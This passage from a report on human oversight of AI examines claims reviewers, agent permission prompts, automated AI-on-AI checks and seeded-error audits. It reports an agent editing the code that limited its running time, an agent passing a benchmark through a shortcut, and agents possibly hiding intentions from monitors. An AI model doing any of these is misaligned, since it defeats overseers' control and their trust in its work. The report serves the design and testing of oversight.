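Holstein and colleagues tested whether pay could correct this. They gave 180 people five minutes to identify up to 30 distorted photographs. Each photograph came with an AI's suggestion and a rough confidence level, and participants could accept the suggestion or solve the photograph themselves. Each participant worked under one of three pay schemes, all with the same maximum.

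| Pay scheme | Suggestions accepted without solving | Accuracy | Photographs finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6p per correct answer | 50.5% | 64.3% | 25.4 |
| 3p per correct answer, plus 3p for solving it oneself | 13.0% | 63.2% | 26.9 |
| 3p per correct answer, plus 6p for solving it oneself when the AI's confidence was low | 19.9% | 65.3% | 23.6 |

The flat bonus changed people's behaviour more than their thinking. People on that scheme chose to solve a photograph and then submitted the AI's answer 38% of the time, compared with 17% under ordinary pay. Some must have agreed with the AI, but others admitted doing it for the bonus.

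The targeted bonus worked better on the photographs where it mattered most, those that people typically judge better than the AI. Accuracy on these rose from 49.9% to 57.3%. The overall gain of one percentage point is statistically significant in the paper's analysis, but with 60 people per group it looks small enough to be chance. People on this scheme also reported more mental effort and worked more slowly, so an employer who wants this kind of care has to accept lower output, about 15 correct answers in five minutes compared with 16 under ordinary pay.

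### Time and authority

The EDPS, the EU's data protection supervisor, says employers should give reviewers stable and fair employment, enough time for each review, training, and freedom to override the system without fear of open or unspoken consequences. It also says employers should not make the reviewer a scapegoat when the whole system fails.

How much time reviewers need depends on the task. EDPS points out that confirming that a photograph shows someone driving takes less time than judging whether it shows an offence. An employer could at least time experts as they read complete files. If that takes nine minutes on average, reviewers with a six-minute quota will leave parts of many files unread.

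The authority to override an AI is of little use if managers discourage reviewers from using it. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they received. Advisers could override it, but EDPS reports that they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from their superiors.

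Productivity targets can have the same effect even when nothing is forbidden. Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, software compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and generated debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but their targets rewarded the number issued, and many staff processed notices without a proper review. A target for agreeing with the AI would be worse, because a reviewer could meet it without reading any files.

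Removing penalties does not guarantee that reviewers will protect the people affected. EDPS describes experiments by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. The professionals were no more inclined to follow an AI designed to be fair than one that was not, and they tended to put their company's interests above fairness. An insurer that wants reviewers to catch wrongful refusals has to tell them that this is their job.

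### Training, rotation and practice

The EDPS recommends showing reviewers examples of the system's failures, and some experimental evidence supports this. In a 2008 laboratory study by Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey, people who had experienced a diagnostic aid's failures during training later checked its advice more thoroughly than people who had only been told it could fail. General AI training was not enough for the doctors in the Pakistani trial. The examples should also include correct recommendations that look odd, or the training may teach reviewers only to object more.

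Mitchell and colleagues propose enforced breaks, rotation between work with and without AI, and regular practice at the underlying task. They also propose keeping reviewing separate from any role that benefits when the AI's output is approved. These proposals are sensible but mostly untested for people who supervise AI agents. The colonoscopy studies conflict on whether skills fade within months, so nobody yet knows how much practice is enough. The case for rotation is stronger for people who watch for rare events, because their attention soon declines.

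### Twelve graders and an accept button

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* describes four workshops in which twelve people with grading experience oversaw an AI that had graded student tests. They had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Most began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their grades with the AI's, which they found slow and frustrating. On reflection, they preferred to look for cases that mattered, such as students just below the pass mark, or cases they expected the AI to handle badly, such as unusual answers.

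They then designed their own screens on paper. Two of the four groups left out the accept and reject buttons for individual tests and kept only a button to finish the job, because deciding on each test drew them back into grading. This design would suit an audit, but an insurer cannot use it for refusals that must wait for a person's decision.

The researchers interpreted the workshops using SMART, a theory of work design in which good work is stimulating, lets people master it, gives them autonomy, connects them with others and makes tolerable demands. Several participants had felt bored or useless, but one who set out to save students from failing because of an AI error enjoyed the task more than the rest of the group. The resulting twelve design considerations include showing reviewers what their corrections achieved and helping them discuss strange cases with colleagues. Some of the considerations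 conflict. For example, a human-like AI might make the work less lonely but the reviewer more biased.

The workshops did not measure how many errors people caught. Grading everything was frustrating, but it made people form their own judgement, so they may have caught more errors that way than with the approaches they preferred.

### The insurer's screen and shift, before and after

Suppose the insurer sends reviewers only its 10,000 most doubtful claims, but their screen still opens with the AI's recommendation and they still handle ten claims an hour all day. The table shows a possible redesign. "Tested" means researchers have tried something similar on another task. None of these experiments involved insurance claims.

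| Before | After | Failure it addresses | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's reasons are on the screen and the file is behind a link | The file and the policy clause are open, without the AI's reasons | Persuasive reasons for wrong answers | Tested, with good results for simple checks |
| The AI's recommendation appears first | The reviewer decides first, and sees the recommendation only when about to refuse a claim that the AI would pay | Anchoring | Tested, with mixed results |
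| A confidence score appears beside each recommendation | The score only selects claims for review | Trust in confident errors | Untested |
| Agreeing takes one click, while overruling takes a form and a supervisor's approval | Every decision takes one sentence that cites a page of the file | Agreeing is less work than disagreeing | Untested |
| Six minutes per claim | Twelve minutes on average, with no timer | Unread files | Untested |
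| A scorecard counts claims cleared and overrides | No targets for either | Pressure to approve | Untested, though pay changed reliance in an experiment |
| Training covers how to use the software | Training includes the AI's past errors and some surprising but correct decisions | Not knowing what errors look like | Partly tested: seeing failures increased checking |
| Reviewers check AI recommendations all day | Two hours a day, with the rest spent on appeals and on claims without AI | Fatigue, fading skills and lack of feedback | Untested |

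Reviewers would not hear appeals against their own decisions, but hearing appeals against other reviewers' decisions would show them what wrongful refusals look like. The one-sided alert gives them a second chance to avoid a wrongful refusal but no warning before a wrong payment, which makes sense if wrongful refusals do more harm.

Reviewing 10,000 claims at twelve minutes each takes 2,000 hours and costs $80,000. That is twice the cost of six-minute reviews, but a fifth of the cost of reviewing all 100,000 claims at six minutes each. Four people could do it in about two hours a day each over a working year.

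With six-minute reviews, the insurer had 1,576 errors in total on these claims. If the redesign raised the detection rate from 50% to 65% and the wrong-override rate stayed at 2%, the total would fall to 1,396. The extra $40,000 would remove 180 errors, at about $220 each. But reviewers with more time and no penalty for disagreeing might also overrule more correct recommendations. If their wrong-override rate rose to 4%, they would wrongly overrule 352 recommendations instead of 176, and the total would be 1,572, almost the same as before the redesign. The insurer should try the changes with a few reviewers first and measure both rates.

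## How can a person supervise an AI agent that takes hundreds of steps?

A claims reviewer judges one finished recommendation at a time. An AI agent carries out a whole task, and may have run commands, changed files and sent messages before there is a result to check. Any of these steps can do harm, even if it leaves no trace in the result.

Suppose the insurer replaces its recommendation software with an agent that handles each claim from start to finish in 40 steps, such as fetching records, updating the database and sending a letter. That makes four million steps a year. At ten seconds each, a person would need about 11,000 hours to approve them all, more than it took to review all 100,000 recommendations at six minutes each.

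Agents therefore ask about only some of their actions. A permission prompt is an agent's request for approval before it acts, such as before running a command that could delete files. The user who set the task usually answers. Mitchell and colleagues point out that this user has to pursue their own goal while judging whether the agent's steps are safe. An insurer can keep its reviewers apart from anyone who profits from refusals, but the person reviewing an agent's steps is usually the one who wants the job finished.

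Reading the log afterwards is not much easier. Passi and Singh describe a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer a trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents, producing a log of 7,230 words.

### Permission prompts and approval fatigue

People who answer many permission prompts tend to stop reading them, which is known as approval fatigue. Some then turn the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, usually because it showed a command but not what the command would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains.

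In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices approved actions this way more often than those who did not. Reviewing the code does not make up for this, because an agent can read a password file or delete data without leaving a sign in the code.

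### Anthropic's test of 1,053 people

In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default in Claude Code, its coding agent, for individual and team subscribers. In this mode, an automated check approves or blocks the agent's actions instead of the user. Anthropic justifies the change in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) with the largest published test of how people answer permission prompts.

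Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for what they knew only as a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran if they did. Testers blocked the command 143 times (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The published figures imply this breakdown:

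| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue seems to explain this drop, but only a small part of the overall failure. Even fresh testers approved about five in six dangerous commands, which breaks and shorter sessions would not have fixed.

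The testers were not working on their own projects, and a developer whose own database was about to disappear might look harder. But low stakes cannot be the whole explanation, because people in another simulation did much better. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people from outside the software industry supervised an imaginary assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of these. They had three advantages that a developer in an ordinary session lacks: there were few prompts to answer, each prompt described its action in plain language, and more than a third of the actions deserved a refusal.

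Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result. It sells agents that run for hours, and reports that business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to code). The comparison also covers only half of the break-even condition. It measures the detection rate *d* but not the wrong-override rate *f*, so a check that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Still, the gap is too wide to dismiss, because even if real users blocked four times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would stop only 54%.

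Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is weaker evidence. Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data, and had a model grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode, so those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The comparison also covered only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged auto mode sessions more often for harmless reasons, the harmful share would look lower even if auto mode did just as much damage overall.

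### What the 39% figure shows

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. People may be approving prompts reflexively, as Anthropic believes, but an attentive reviewer would also approve nearly all of them because most concern safe commands. Similarly, OpenAI's automated reviewer for its own coding agent approves about 99% of the requests it receives.

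The 39% shows that the same users will push back when the agent asks them something they have an opinion about, but not that they catch dangerous plans. A user may reject a plan because the agent misunderstood the task, because they prefer another approach, or because reading it changed their mind about what they want. Nobody has reported how many of the rejected plans were bad, or how many bad plans users approved. To compare plans with prompts fairly, researchers would have to plant a dangerous step in a plan, as Anthropic did with commands.

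### Limits, plans and audits

Instead of answering constant prompts, the user can set limits before the agent starts, such as restricting which folders it may open, capping its spending or forbidding it to delete anything. These limits work best when software enforces them. Passi and Singh recall that when the company Sakana AI tested an agent for scientific research, the agent tried to edit the code that limited its running time instead of making its experiments faster.

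People also find it hard to commit to limits in advance. Another group in Yan's experiment set four rules before the agent started, for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each, and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions as the agent worked. They then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Overall, this group blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than people who were asked to approve every action. Yan added some participants to this group without random assignment, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

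Specific limits work much better. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave three coding agents tasks such as clearing out old experiment files. The agents sometimes also tried to delete a colleague's files, because the request did not say whose files to remove. When the researchers added a sentence stating which files, jobs or services the agent could touch, no agent proposed an action outside those limits in 384 runs. However, the researchers took these sentences from the answer key, while a real user has to work out the limits in advance.

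The computational biologists whom Passi and Singh observed argued about how much detail to give an agent. A sparse prompt contained little more than the goal and the data, while a full one also spelled out intermediate steps and file conventions. With a sparse prompt, the agent chose the method itself, sometimes badly. Writing a full prompt required the scientists to do much of the thinking themselves, and their supervisor worried that it could "smuggle a solution" into the instructions. In one small trial, the agent did slightly better with the full prompt but cost more to run.

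Approving a plan is less work than approving every step, and a plan is usually more informative to the user than a line of code. But the agent may not follow the plan. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, most of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. The developers configured agents in advance, planned with them, watched them work and reviewed the results, but they also took shortcuts, such as accepting passed tests as proof that code was correct. Mitchell and colleagues cite the same interviews as evidence that developers habitually treat a plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent will do.

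An error in the biology laboratory shows how a sound plan can go wrong. One task was to label, from video, when a walking fly's leg was on the ground and when it was in the air. Some programming languages count frames from zero and others from one, so an agent that moves data between them without adjusting attaches every label to the wrong frame. The code still runs, and the graph looks plausible. Someone watching the agent work would probably miss the error unless they knew to check how the frames lined up.

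An audit afterwards can catch errors like this, but only if it covers the work as well as the result. In another task, the agent had to compare how fast a group of flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have computed an average for each fly and then combined them, but it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the answer fell within the tolerance of the laboratory's benchmark and passed. The scientists discovered the shortcut only when they reconstructed what the agent had done. They had a reason to spend that time because they were testing the agent. A user who delegated the task to save time would be less likely to check its work so closely.

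### Letting AI check AI

Automated checks are the only one of these alternatives that can examine every risky step without taking up a person's time. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one. Actions that only read files, and edits inside the project folder, go ahead without a check. For most other actions, a separate model makes a quick decision that errs towards blocking. If the decision is to block, the model reviews it with more reasoning. The model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot influence its decision. A blocked agent looks for another way to do the task, and the user takes over after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

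OpenAI has a similar system. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with 10,000 actions inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed within a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent can do little damage. The automated reviewer examined the other 720 and refused seven. The agent found a safer route in four of those cases and asked the user in the other three.

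At the same rates, the insurer's four million steps would produce 288,000 permission prompts a year under manual approval. With an automated check, only 1,200 questions would reach a person, and a reviewer could spend six minutes on each and finish in 120 hours. These rates come from programming, so they are only a rough guide. Sending people fewer questions also does not guarantee good answers. In a third group in Yan's experiment, a model escalated all seven overreaching actions to the participants, who still approved 46% of them.

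How much the check itself misses varies enormously between tests.

| Test of an automated check | Bad actions missed | Acceptable actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, commands shown to paid testers | 11% | Not reported |
| Anthropic, 52 real cases of an agent overreaching | 17% | 0.4%, measured on 10,000 ordinary actions |
| Trębacz and colleagues, synthetic cases of overreaching | 10% | 1% |
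| Yang and colleagues, three products with the original requests | 54–93% | 10–37% |
| Yang and colleagues, the same actions with limits stated | 8–26% | 2–3% |

Miss rates were high in Yang and colleagues' study because 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read, so the check had no access to it. Switching to a stronger model did not solve this. For Claude Code, misses fell from 10 in 24 to 1 in 24, but only because the stronger model refused to answer and the product treats a refusal as a block. With the stronger model, Claude Code also blocked far more legitimate work.

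Anthropic's engineers similarly found that when the check missed a dangerous action in real cases, it had usually detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. A user who asks an agent to "clean up" some work, for example, may not mean it to overwrite the project's history. Because the check can only infer what the user meant, a user's time is probably better spent stating the limits once than approving hundreds of commands.

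The main objection to AI checking AI is that the two may share blind spots. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same for more accurate models, and for models from the same developer. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show how this weakens a second check. If two models accept shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of false claims, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, then:

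share of false claims both accept = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Suppose two models each accept 10% of false claims. If their errors are independent, both accept 1% of false claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, both accept 3.7%, so nearly four times as many false claims get past the pair.

Using a checker from a different family of models helped little in a study by Gorbett and colleagues. When they measured the models' internal activity, pairing different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but reduced the share of false claims that both models accepted only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the activity, the share rose slightly. Making the checker more accurate may therefore matter more than choosing one from a different family. The study tested open-weight models on fixed statements, and nobody knows how closely the figures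 apply to agents' actions.

A model is also a poor judge of its own work. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that models rated an action as safer when it appeared as their own earlier turn in a conversation than when it was shown to them in a new conversation. Anthropic and OpenAI both use a separate model call for the check, which should avoid much of this problem.

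Shared blind spots are a reason to add a different kind of check, but a person approving commands may not provide one. In Anthropic's test, the testers blocked 15% of the commands that auto mode caught and only 5% of those that it missed. Adding their decisions to auto mode's would have raised the number of blocked commands from 937 to 943. Someone who knew the project might have blocked more of the commands that auto mode missed. Software limits would help even if neither the person nor the model noticed a problem.

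The companies do not present their checks as complete protection. Trębacz and colleagues say that testers found ways to mislead their check, and that it cannot protect against an agent that deliberately hides its intentions. The check also never examines what happens inside the sandbox.

### Designing agents around the reviewer's attention

Mitchell and colleagues accept automated checks for anything that does not need judgement, but they think developers should design the rest of the system around what a person can attend to. They argue that poor oversight can make later agents harder to oversee, because developers often train models on people's reactions. If a tired user approves whatever reads smoothly, and developers count that approval as a success in training, the next model will learn to write confident summaries and simple plans that invite quick approval. This is plausible, but they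 do not show that it has happened.

The central recommendation is to treat a person's attention as scarce. An agent should have clear limits within which it can act without asking. It should finish a sensible unit of work and then show all the changes together, so the reviewer can judge related actions as a whole. Before a consequential step, it should stop and ask the reviewer a real question, such as "What assumption does this approval rest on?" For the insurer, this might mean that the agent gathers the records without prompting anyone, and a person reviews the complete file once before the agent sends a refusal.

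Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines, because a search engine returns something to evaluate while an agent asks for permission to act, and because agents are changing too fast for habits to catch up. The evidence from ordinary use is mixed. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code let it run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and very experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic suggests that they had moved from approving each step to stepping in when needed. Some of the rise may occur because people who approve every action have less need to interrupt. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing information or a correction, and the figures do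 not measure how often an interruption prevented harm.

Others object that better explanations and logs will solve the problem, or that well-aligned models will make oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a clearer log does not help someone too tired to read it, and that no one has yet built agents reliable enough to go unsupervised. Both answers are sound, but researchers still need to test the group's proposals. Testing becomes more urgent as automated checks improve, because Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and people who rarely review anything else may have lost the attention and skill to do it well.

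## How can an organisation tell whether its oversight works?

When a reviewer approves the refusal of a claim, the computer records a name, a decision and a time, whether the reviewer read the whole file or never opened it. An organisation may have a legal duty to keep such records, but they mainly prove that somebody was there. Careful review can therefore become a formality without managers seeing any change.

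Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, argues that organisations need evidence when they claim to have meaningful oversight. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. This is the right standard, but an organisation can apply it only if it knows which of the AI's outputs were wrong. Most organisations instead use figures they already collect.

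### Four figures that mislead

The override rate is the share of the AI's recommendations that reviewers change. In terms of the rates used for the invented insurer, it equals *p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*. Very different reviewers can all have an override rate of 1%:

| Situation | AI error rate | Detection rate | Wrong-override rate | Wrong decisions left per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent AI, perfect reviewer | 1% | 100% | 0% | 0 |
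| Poor AI, absent-minded reviewer | 10% | 10% | 0% | 9,000 |
| The insurer's AI, reviewer who overrules 1% of claims at random | 2% | 1% | 1% | 2,960 |

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a paper on AI in software security, suggests comparing the override rate with the AI's measured error rate. On this view, someone who never overrides an AI that is known to make mistakes is not reviewing its decisions. That inference is fair over thousands of cases but not over a hundred. If the AI is wrong 2% of the time, a reviewer who catches half of its errors and never overrides a correct decision still has a 37% chance of overriding nothing in 100 claims. A plausible override rate also proves little. The insurer's original reviewers overrode 2.96% of all claims, which is more than the AI's error rate, but about two-thirds of their overrides were wrong.

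Time per case can rule out a real review but can't confirm one. Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so a time that short, if accurate, means no real review took place. A reviewer who took six minutes may have been on the phone, or may have studied the AI's reasons instead of the file. Averages also hide differences between cases. A reviewer who spends 21 minutes on a quarter of the claims and one minute on the rest averages six minutes, and that split could be sensible prioritising or neglect.

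Agreement between reviewers can rise as reviewing gets worse. Two of the insurer's original reviewers, working independently on the same claims, would agree on about 95% of them, while two people who approve everything would agree on 100%. Statisticians can correct for agreement expected by chance, but reviewers who both saw the AI's recommendation first may agree because it swayed them.

A successful appeal usually identifies a real error. But people don't complain when an insurer wrongly pays them, and many who are wrongly refused don't complain either. If 5% of patients appeal, as Cigna expected for PxDx denials, 500 wrongful refusals produce 25 appeals. A rise to 50 appeals could mean twice as many wrongful refusals or a simpler appeal form.

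### Seeded errors

A more direct test is to place known mistakes, called seeded errors, among real cases and count how many the reviewers catch. Anthropic tested permission prompts this way, though with hired testers rather than its own staff.

In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) propose that governments ask AI developers what share of deliberately planted flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, gets past both the automated monitors and the people behind them. Their employer, Apollo Research, has planted failures in records of agents' work to test Anthropic's and OpenAI's automated checks, but they know of no published test of the human reviewers. At Anthropic, monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week and people review about 50, so it matters a good deal how well they review them.

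Airport security has used seeded errors for years. Threat image projection inserts an X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the picture of a passenger's bag, typically for 1–4% of bags. When the screener reports a suspicious item, the system shows whether it was a projection. If it was, the screener checks the bag again without it. Because real bombs are very rare, projections also give screeners something to find, which should help keep them alert.

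*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues) analysed 1.2 million projections, which are images of prohibited items inserted into X-rays of bags, shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. It compared the screeners' scores with their results in almost 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through in their bags. Screeners who spotted more projections also tended to spot more of the real items. But they found only 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for projections, so a screener who scores 90% on projections probably misses more than a tenth of real threats. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing screeners or years than for estimating how many real threats would get through.

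Average scores rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether the screeners had improved or had begun to recognise the images. The system also provided no usable count of false alarms, so it measured something like *d* but not *f*.

Results from the United States are mostly secret. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *TSA Should Ensure Testing Data Are Complete and Fully Used* (2016) that the data were incomplete. Nearly 14% of airports reported no projection results in 2013, partly because new X-ray machines were incompatible with the software. GAO says the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs the screening, has since carried out the recommendation to collect them.

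### How many errors does a test need?

The precision of a measured detection rate depends on the number of errors in the test, not the number of claims. For a 95% confidence interval, the usual approximation is:

errors needed = 1.96² × *d*(1 − *d*) / margin²

If *d* is near 50% and the insurer wants to know it to within ten percentage points, it needs about 96 errors (3.84 × 0.25 / 0.01). Halving the margin to five points takes four times as many.

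Natural errors are expensive to collect. At a 2% error rate, the insurer would have to recheck about 4,800 claims in full to find 96 errors. If it rechecked only the doubtful claims that its AI flags for review, where 12% of recommendations are wrong, it would need to recheck 800. Seeding supplies the 96 errors directly. The table assumes that a full recheck takes 18 minutes, preparing a seeded claim takes an hour, reviewing a seeded claim takes 12 minutes, and all staff time costs $40 an hour.

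| Source of the 96 errors | Claims to examine | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural errors among all claims | 4,800 | 1,440 | $57,600 |
| Natural errors among flagged claims | 800 | 240 | $9,600 |
| Seeded errors | 96 | 115 | $4,600 |

Seeding has the biggest advantage when errors are rare and severe. If the AI wrongly refuses urgent surgery 20 times a year, the insurer would have to recheck every claim for almost five years to collect 96 cases. It could write 96 realistic cases in a few weeks.

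Although ten points is a wide margin, the estimate is often precise enough for the decision at hand. Suppose *f* is 2% and the reviewers catch 48 of the 96 errors, so *d* is probably between 40% and 60%. They would need to catch 98% of errors to break even when reviewing all 100,000 claims, but only 15% when reviewing just the flagged claims. The test therefore shows that reviewing everything adds errors while reviewing the flagged claims removes them, and a more precise estimate would not change either conclusion.

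### A blind second review

Seeded errors can't show how often the AI is wrong or how often reviewers overrule it when it is right. To measure both, a second examiner has to decide a random sample of real claims without seeing the AI's recommendation or the first reviewer's decision. The Houston Forensic Science Center, a public crime laboratory, introduced a version of this for firearms evidence in 2015, in which a second analyst examines the evidence without knowing what the first one found.

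The second examiner also makes mistakes. Suppose they catch 90% of the AI's errors and wrongly dispute 1% of its correct recommendations. In a sample of 4,800 claims, they would find 86 of the 96 errors and raise 47 false objections. More than a third of their objections would be wrong, so a third person has to settle the disagreements. Even then, the process will miss errors that both the first reviewer and the second examiner overlook, which makes the first reviewer look better than they are. Auditors of the US food-benefit programme reduce this problem by interviewing households again, which can give them information missing from the original file.

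*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) recommends counting the defects in AI-generated work and also recording how severe they are and how long they take to find. For an insurer, an error found before a refusal letter goes out is much less serious than one found a year later.

The insurer can also use each method to check the other. Ghanem proposes dividing the miss rate on the AI's own errors by the miss rate on independently seeded ones. If reviewers miss 75% of the AI's own errors and 50% of the seeded ones, the ratio is 1.5. Ghanem takes a ratio above 1 as a sign that the reviewer shares the AI's blind spots, perhaps because they read its answer first. The seeded errors could also have been too easy to spot. In either case, the insurer should not rely on the 50% as an estimate of how many of the AI's own errors reviewers miss.

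### Making the seeds realistic, secret and safe

Artificial-looking seeds may have only a small effect on the measured miss rate. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, report that about one in six projected images looks wrong. For example, a bomb may seem to pass through the solid heel of a shoe or lie at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. They tested 83 screeners on 600 images and found that only the odd angles made threats easier to spot. Without the oddly angled images, the airport's miss rate would rise only from 11.7% to 12.8%.

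The choice of errors may matter more. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to several AI reviewing tools. The best tool caught 71. Every tool missed the same seven errors, all of them omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. Human reviewers may have different weaknesses, but an insurer that seeds only wrong codes and misread dates will not learn whether its reviewers notice a missing letter from a surgeon. It is probably best to model seeded errors on those that appeals and second reviews have already uncovered.

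A realistic test also depends on how often seeds appear, because people catch a larger share of errors when errors are more common. If the insurer put all 96 seeds into one week's flagged claims, it would mostly learn how its reviewers perform in a very unusual week. Spread over a year, the seeds would make up about 1% of the flagged claims.

Reviewers who recognise a test will try harder. GAO's *TSA Improved Covert Testing but Needs to Conduct More Risk-Informed Tests* (2019) compared covert checkpoint tests run by local staff at US airports with the same tests run by a team from headquarters. Screeners did better in the local tests. At one airport, the official in charge of testing stood at the checkpoint during tests, and at another, a screener said that the testers always used the same bag. Whoever designs the test cases should therefore be independent of the managers whose results depend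 on them, and should change the cases regularly.

An organisation can keep its tests secret if it takes enough care. The Houston laboratory studied how real evidence arrives in each section before it made up mock cases. Hund, Neuman and colleagues (2019), in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*, report that the laboratory submitted 973 mock cases between 2015 and 2018 and completed 901, and that analysts recognised only 51 as tests. The laboratory was still submitting blind tests in 2025. An insurer could likewise let reviewers mark any claim they suspect is a seed, and leave out the seeds they identify.

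A seed must never affect a real person. If the insurer reversed a correct recommendation on a live claim and the reviewer missed the error, a patient could lose treatment because of the test. It is safer to copy an old claim whose right answer is known, change the identifying details, and have software intercept the decision before any letter or payment goes out. The insurer should test that interception first. It also has to keep seeded claims out of its accounts and its AI's training data. If airport screeners only ever see projected threats, they may wrongly assume that a bag is safe once the system indicates that it contains no projection.

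Small samples make it easy to treat staff unfairly. If four reviewers share 96 seeds, each sees 24, and each person's score has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. One could catch 15 and another 9 by chance. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 projections per screener were enough to compare groups if the images were hard enough. They recommend a higher standard for decisions that affect an individual, such as compulsory retraining. The strictest version required between 357 and 728 projections in six months, more than the 345 that the average screener saw. The insurer should tell reviewers that it uses seeds, show them the answer soon after each one, and use the scores to assess the process before using them to assess individuals or set pay.

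### Drills in stopping and reversing

Seeded test cases and second reviews do not show whether anyone can stop a failing system. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to look at it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. A test of detection alone would not have revealed that delay.

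The insurer could hold an unannounced drill. A manager tells the team that the AI has been refusing every claim for a certain drug since Monday, and times how long they take to halt it, list the affected patients and prepare corrected letters. The insurer handles about 50 claims an hour, so a delay of two and a half hours in halting the AI would mean about 125 more decisions.

The drill should also cover what happens while the AI is off. Deciding 400 claims a day by hand, at 18 minutes each, would take 15 full-time people, but the insurer has four part-time reviewers. They may have the authority to stop the AI but hesitate to do so, because a backlog would start to build within the hour.

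### When to redesign or withdraw the review

An organisation should decide before a test which results would make it change course, since almost any score can look acceptable afterwards. Withdrawing a review step does not have to mean that the AI decides alone. If mistakes would do grave harm, people should take the decision back. For the insurer, any of these results should be enough:

- Reviewers overrule wrong recommendations no more often than right ones. Their objections then carry no information, and their control is nominal.
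- Even at the top of the margin of error for *d*, the mistakes they fix do less harm than the mistakes they introduce.
- They miss severe errors as often as ordinary ones.
- Stopping the AI takes longer than it takes for a wrong decision to do permanent harm. A person then has to approve such decisions before they take effect.
- A second round of tests finds the same weakness as the first, and nobody has acted on it. TSA's inspectors submitted nine security weaknesses to a new process for fixing them after 2015. By September 2018, GAO found, the process had not formally resolved any.

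## What does the law require, and does it produce real control?

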